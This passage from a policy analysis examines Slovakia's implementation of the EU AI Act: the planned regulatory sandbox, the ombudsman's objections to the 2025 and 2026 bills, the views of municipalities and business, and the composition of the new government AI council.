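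During the tests, the authority advises the company on what the Act requires and watches for risks. If it finds a serious risk that the company cannot reduce, it can suspend or end the tests. When the project involves personal data, the data protection office must also take part.

At the end of the sandbox, the company receives a report on what it did, the results and what it learned. The report does not certify the system, so the company still has to show that the system meets the high-risk requirements. But certification bodies and market surveillance authorities must take the report into account favourably, which should make their checks faster.

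Protection from fines is probably the sandbox's main attraction. The authority cannot fine a company under the AI Act for a breach in the sandbox if the company keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The protection extends to other laws, such as the GDPR, only if the authority responsible for that law took an active part in the sandbox and gave guidance. The company is still liable for damages, so a job applicant harmed by the tests could sue.

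### Slovakia's sandbox

The 2025 draft was meant to set the conditions for a Slovak sandbox, according to its explanatory memorandum. In June 2026, the government plenipotentiary for AI and the president of the IT Association of Slovakia presented plans for a national AI strategy that would include a chapter on sandboxes and compliance with the AI Act. In *Národná stratégia pre umelú inteligenciu (NAIS)*, Štefánek and Fitoš (2026) said they wanted the government to discuss the strategy and the AI bill together and expected it to approve the strategy in August. The presentation gave no operator, budget or opening date for the sandbox, and all three remain unconfirmed.

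The AI Act assigns the running of the regulatory sandbox to a national competent authority. In Slovakia this would most likely be MIRRI or whichever office the final law puts in charge of market surveillance, so the sandbox depends on the same law as the inspections. If that law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the authority will have seven months before the EU deadline to hire specialists, publish entry criteria and open the programme.

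Money to open a sandbox by August 2027 may be harder to find. Štefánek and Fitoš described the strategy as the first step towards investment through Slovakia's plan for EU funds in 2028–2034. Those funds will come too late, so the first staff and equipment would need money from the state budget or existing EU programmes.

One of the strategy's principles was that developers of low-risk and medium-risk AI should avoid any contact with the regulator. This fits the Act reasonably well, since a company that makes a spam filter has little to gain from a sandbox. The Slovak sandbox would therefore probably serve a fairly small group of companies with high-risk systems, such as medical software or hiring tools. A country as small as Slovakia may not have enough of them to justify a permanent team.

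Slovakia may instead share a sandbox with other member states. The Czech Republic would be a practical partner, partly because Czech administrative law already lets people submit documents in Slovak. Sharing would spread the cost of specialists, although Slovakia would still need its own authority to take part and to supervise the companies afterwards. The Commission's proposal for the omnibus also included an EU-level sandbox, run by the AI Office from 2028, according to a document from the Council of the EU (Rada Európskej únie). It would open after the national deadline and be most useful to companies whose systems the AI Office itself supervises, so a firm like the one in Prešov would still depend on a national or shared sandbox.

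## What Slovak institutions, companies and civil society have said

The most detailed objections to the Slovak AI law come from the ombudsman (Verejný ochranca práv), who investigates complaints that public authorities have violated people's rights. He commented on both the 2025 draft and the 2026 bill, and marked every comment as fundamental, so MIRRI had to discuss with him any comment it rejected. He does not object to the AI Act itself.

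### How the ombudsman became a rights body

On 2 November 2024, the EU deadline, Slovakia submitted its list of fundamental rights bodies under Article 77 of the AI Act, naming the ombudsman and the Office for Personal Data Protection. Nobody had discussed this with the ombudsman beforehand. At a later meeting with MIRRI, the ombudsman learned that the state had acted under time pressure and could still change the list.

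In an opinion dated 18 October 2024, fifteen days before the notification, the Ministry of Justice warned that the new duties would probably increase the administrative burden on the notified bodies and force them to revise their procedures. It wanted the state to take the necessary staff and money into account. The ombudsman cited this opinion in both sets of comments.

The ombudsman objected that the 2025 draft in effect wrote the November 2024 notification into law, so any later change to the hurried list would have required an amendment. He did not repeat this objection to the 2026 bill, perhaps because MIRRI had fixed the problem.

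### Where the ombudsman cannot act

Within its own jurisdiction, a rights body can use Article 77 to obtain documentation on a high-risk system and, if the documents are not enough, ask the market surveillance authority to have the system tested. The notification did not extend the ombudsman's mandate, which covers the conduct, decisions and inaction of public authorities but not private companies. Slovak law also excludes police investigators, prosecutors and courts from the mandate.

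Many high-risk systems are used in these areas. The ombudsman mentions banking, insurance, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and the judiciary. He could ask for the documentation of an AI system that a town hall used to decide who gets a social benefit, but not of one that a bank in Košice used to refuse a loan, even if the bank's system treated people with disabilities unfairly.

The data protection office partly fills this gap by supervising how private companies handle personal data. But a bank can handle an applicant's data lawfully and still discriminate against the applicant. The ombudsman therefore suggested also involving the Slovak National Centre for Human Rights, the commissioner for children and the commissioner for persons with disabilities, and clearly defining what each would cover.

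The Centre looks like the most useful addition. It is Slovakia's equality body, and the country's anti-discrimination law applies to employers and banks as well as public offices. If MIRRI is right that the list can change, Slovakia could add the Centre with a new notification, without waiting for parliament. Courts and prosecutors would remain a problem because their independence limits what any outside body can examine.

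### Cooperation with the supervisor

The ombudsman also asked for "stable and formalised" cooperation with the market surveillance authority and the sectoral supervisors. Neither draft defined such cooperation. The request has become more important since the AI omnibus made rights bodies depend on the market surveillance authority for documentation. Someone has to decide which office receives their requests, how quickly it must answer and what happens if it refuses.

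The 2025 draft did contain one rule on contact between them, in section 8. The ombudsman would have received notice of every serious incident affecting fundamental rights, even those outside his mandate. For example, he would have heard about an incident at a private insurer without being able to investigate the insurer.

The ombudsman objected that these notices would create paperwork and that the draft did not explain what he should do with them. His ordinary procedure is meant for individual suspicions that an authority has violated someone's rights. He argued that a serious incident needs a separate remedy, mainly from the market surveillance authority. This seems right, because that authority, unlike the ombudsman, can order a company to correct or withdraw a system.

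In his comments on the 2026 bill, he no longer mentions the notices. He says the bill leaves out his powers entirely, whereas he had earlier made an exception for section 8. MIRRI therefore seems to have dropped the rule without replacing it with a better one.

### If the supervisor itself violates rights

The market surveillance authority will be a public body, so the ombudsman can investigate it. If it received dozens of complaints about a hiring tool and did nothing for a year, its inaction could violate the applicants' rights. The ombudsman wanted the law to set out how he would review the quality of supervision in such a case, and what corrective measures would follow. The corrective measures matter because the Slovak ombudsman can propose measures to an authority but cannot impose them.

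The ombudsman first raised this objection about MIRRI and then about the Office for Digital Integrity. His objection to MIRRI may be relevant again because the August version names the ministry as coordinator.

Under the omnibus, the ombudsman would have to request AI Act documentation from the supervisor, even for a system that the supervisor had failed to check. He could instead use his own statute to demand files from public authorities, but this would not help if the authority had never collected the company's documents.

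### Money and staff

Neither draft's impact assessment listed the ombudsman's office among the affected bodies. The ombudsman asked MIRRI to add it and to include its costs in the budget tables. He expects to need specialists in law and AI, equipment and software licences, training for other staff, outside experts, and secure systems for companies' confidential documents. The office would also need stronger AI tools than the simple ones it has now.

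He gave no total because the cost depends on how far his mandate reaches, which he considers still unclear. The lack of a figure weakens his case with a finance ministry, but he is hardly to blame, since the state had not told him what the job involved. He warned that without more money his office would carry out the new task only formally and the protection of rights would suffer.

The AI Act gives limited support to his request for money, because the duty in Article 70 to provide enough money and staff does not cover rights bodies. The request therefore depends mostly on the Slovak budget process.

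The ombudsman's two sets of comments overlap heavily. The table compares the problems he found in each draft.

| Subject | 2025 draft | 2026 bill, early version |
|---|---|---|
| His powers under Article 77 | Missing, apart from incident notices | Missing |
| List of rights bodies | In effect fixed by law | No objection |
| Notices of serious incidents | Sent to him even outside his mandate | No objection |
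| Cooperation with supervisors | Undefined | Undefined |
| Suspected breach by the supervisor | No procedure for a case against MIRRI | No procedure for a case against the Office for Digital Integrity |
| Budget | Nothing for public bodies other than MIRRI | His office missing from the tables |

MIRRI's reply to these comments is unconfirmed, as are any changes it made to the August version because of them. The overall results of the two interministerial reviews are also unconfirmed, including the number of comments and how many MIRRI accepted. The early 2026 version still had most of the gaps the ombudsman pointed out in the 2025 draft, so his first round of comments had only a modest effect.

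### Towns and the scope of the law

On 28 September 2026, a month after the bill reached the government, the chair of the association of Slovak towns and municipalities (ZMOS) argued that a single separate law is not enough to deal with AI. According to Teraz.sk's *ZMOS* (2026), the association sees new questions of responsibility, protection and human control.

This could be a criticism of the bill or a request for changes to other laws as well. The second seems more likely, because the bill mainly organises supervision and most of a town's legal problems with AI fall under other laws. For example, if a town uses an AI system to rank applicants for municipal flats, the AI Act would probably treat the system as high-risk and require human oversight. But data protection law governs the applicants' data, and the rules on administrative decisions determine what reasons an applicant can expect.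 If the ranking is wrong, someone still has to decide whether the mayor, the official who accepted it or the supplier is responsible.

The ZMOS argument is sound but limited, and it does not justify delaying the bill. Slovakia needs a supervisory authority whatever it does with its other laws, and an authority that answers questions from municipal staff would help with some of these problems. Small municipalities would benefit most, since a village with three employees is unlikely to have a lawyer who knows the AI Act.

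### Business and the burden of the rules

The IT Association of Slovakia has the most visible role among business groups, since its president helped present the plans for a national AI strategy. One principle of the strategy is to keep developers of low-risk and medium-risk AI away from the regulator. This conflicts with the AI Act on one point, the transparency rules, because an authority must be able to step in if a company hides from its customers that they are talking to a chatbot.

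Three employers' associations also have seats on the government's new AI council, which gives them a permanent channel to MIRRI. Their positions on the bill are unconfirmed, as are those of the AI industry association ASAI, the law firm Havel & Partners, the research institute KInIT and the data protection office.

Companies that want to follow the AI Act probably lose more from the delay than those that break the Act. They have no designated Slovak authority to ask and may pay a law firm for advice that the eventual authority rejects, which is hardest on small firms.

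### The prime minister's call for tough regulation

Prime Minister Robert Fico said on 13 November 2026, in connection with an EU summit, that AI must be "toughly regulated", according to Teraz.sk's *Fico* (2026). He also said AI was moving to the front of the EU's agenda, so he was probably talking about European rules rather than the Slovak bill.

His remark came less than four months after the omnibus had postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Tougher regulation at EU level would mean either amending the AI Act again or enforcing it more strictly. Slovakia has limited room to be tougher alone, because the Act harmonises the requirements for AI systems across the EU so that companies do not face 27 different sets. A member state cannot simply add its own tests for medical software or hiring tools.

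Slovakia may still set stricter limits on remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in street camera footage, and give workers more protection when employers use AI. But the government would contribute most by providing a supervisor with enough staff to inspect companies. Fico's own government is responsible for the late bill.

The IT Association wants most developers not to have to deal with the regulator. A government could satisfy both the association and Fico by inspecting high-risk systems closely and leaving most other software alone. They would disagree if the association wanted lighter supervision of high-risk systems, or if Fico wanted to extend strict duties to ordinary software.

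### Who has a seat on the AI council

In November 2026 there was a dispute over whom the government consults. On 8 April the cabinet had approved a new Government Council for Digital Transformation and Artificial Intelligence, which replaced an older council for the digitalisation of public administration and the single digital market. MIRRI's *Štatút Rady vlády Slovenskej republiky pre digitálnu transformáciu a umelú inteligenciu* (2026), the new council's statute, defines the council as an advisory and coordinating body that must meet at least twice a year. The council can examine whether digital bills fit together, but its resolutions are only recommendations to the government.

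The minister who heads MIRRI chairs the council. The statute provides for 42 voting members:

| Group | Votes |
|---|---|
| Ministries and the deputy prime minister for the recovery plan | 17 |
| Other national public bodies, including the data protection office | 12 |
| IT Association and employers' associations | 4 |
| Towns, municipalities and regions | 3 |
| Civil society organisations | 3 |
| Universities, the Academy of Sciences and trade unions | 3 |

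Ministries and other national bodies have 29 votes and can pass a resolution without other members' support. The government plenipotentiary for AI is a member but cannot vote. The ombudsman has no seat, and neither do the National Bank of Slovakia and the Slovak Trade Inspection, two of the likely sectoral supervisors.

Slovensko.Digital, a civic association that monitors the state's IT projects, was a member of the old council, according to the minutes of a council meeting, MIRRI's *Záznam XXVII. zasadnutie RV SR* (2024). The group proposed two agenda items for a later meeting, covered in MIRRI's *Záznam XXVIII. zasadnutie RV SR* (2025). One was about opening the interfaces through which outside software can connect to state systems, and the other was about the quality and oversight of the IT projects that the state was publishing at the time.

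MIRRI did not invite Slovensko.Digital to the new AI council. The ministry explained that the council would focus on AI and the digital agenda, not on eGovernment (the state's electronic services), according to Teraz.sk's *Rezort investícií nepozval Slovensko.Digital do novej rady pre AI* (2026).

This reason is hard to reconcile with the council's statute. The first task the statute lists is to coordinate the digitalisation of public administration, with a focus on electronic services for people and companies. According to TASR's *Government to Set-up New Council for Digital Transformation and AI* (2026), the ministry itself had announced in April that the council would deal with eGovernment systems. The statute also reserves the three civil society seats for groups active in information technology or the digital agenda, a description that fits Slovensko.Digital.

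The group had already clashed with the ministry in October 2025, when MIRRI suspended some projects for modernising the state's electronic services. TASR's *Slovensko.Digital* (2025) reports that the group saw this as confirming its criticism that the ministry was preparing such projects unlawfully and without transparency. The group also complained that MIRRI had not made clear which projects it was suspending or for how long.

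Cedar News' *Migaľ má so Slovensko.Digital ďalší konflikt. Kvôli miestu v rade vlády* (2026), which reposts a summary from the Slovak technology site Živé.sk, reports that the minister, Samuel Migaľ, left out a group that had criticised him over the modernisation of the government portal Slovensko.sk. That does not prove he was retaliating. The new council has only three civil society seats, no group is entitled to one, and the statute sets no procedure for choosing among groups. But the official reason is weak, so the suspicion is understandable, and an open call for candidates would have avoided much of it. The group's answer to the ministry is unconfirmed.

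The exclusion probably had no effect on the AI bill, which had reached the government more than two months earlier. It is more likely to matter when the state starts using more AI. MIRRI wants to buy AI tools centrally for other ministries. Slovensko.Digital, which studies state IT contracts, could notice a bad purchase early, but without a seat it can no longer put the purchase on the council's agenda. It can still comment on draft laws like anyone else and, once Slovakia has a market surveillance authority, complain to that authority about a ministry's AI system under Article 85.
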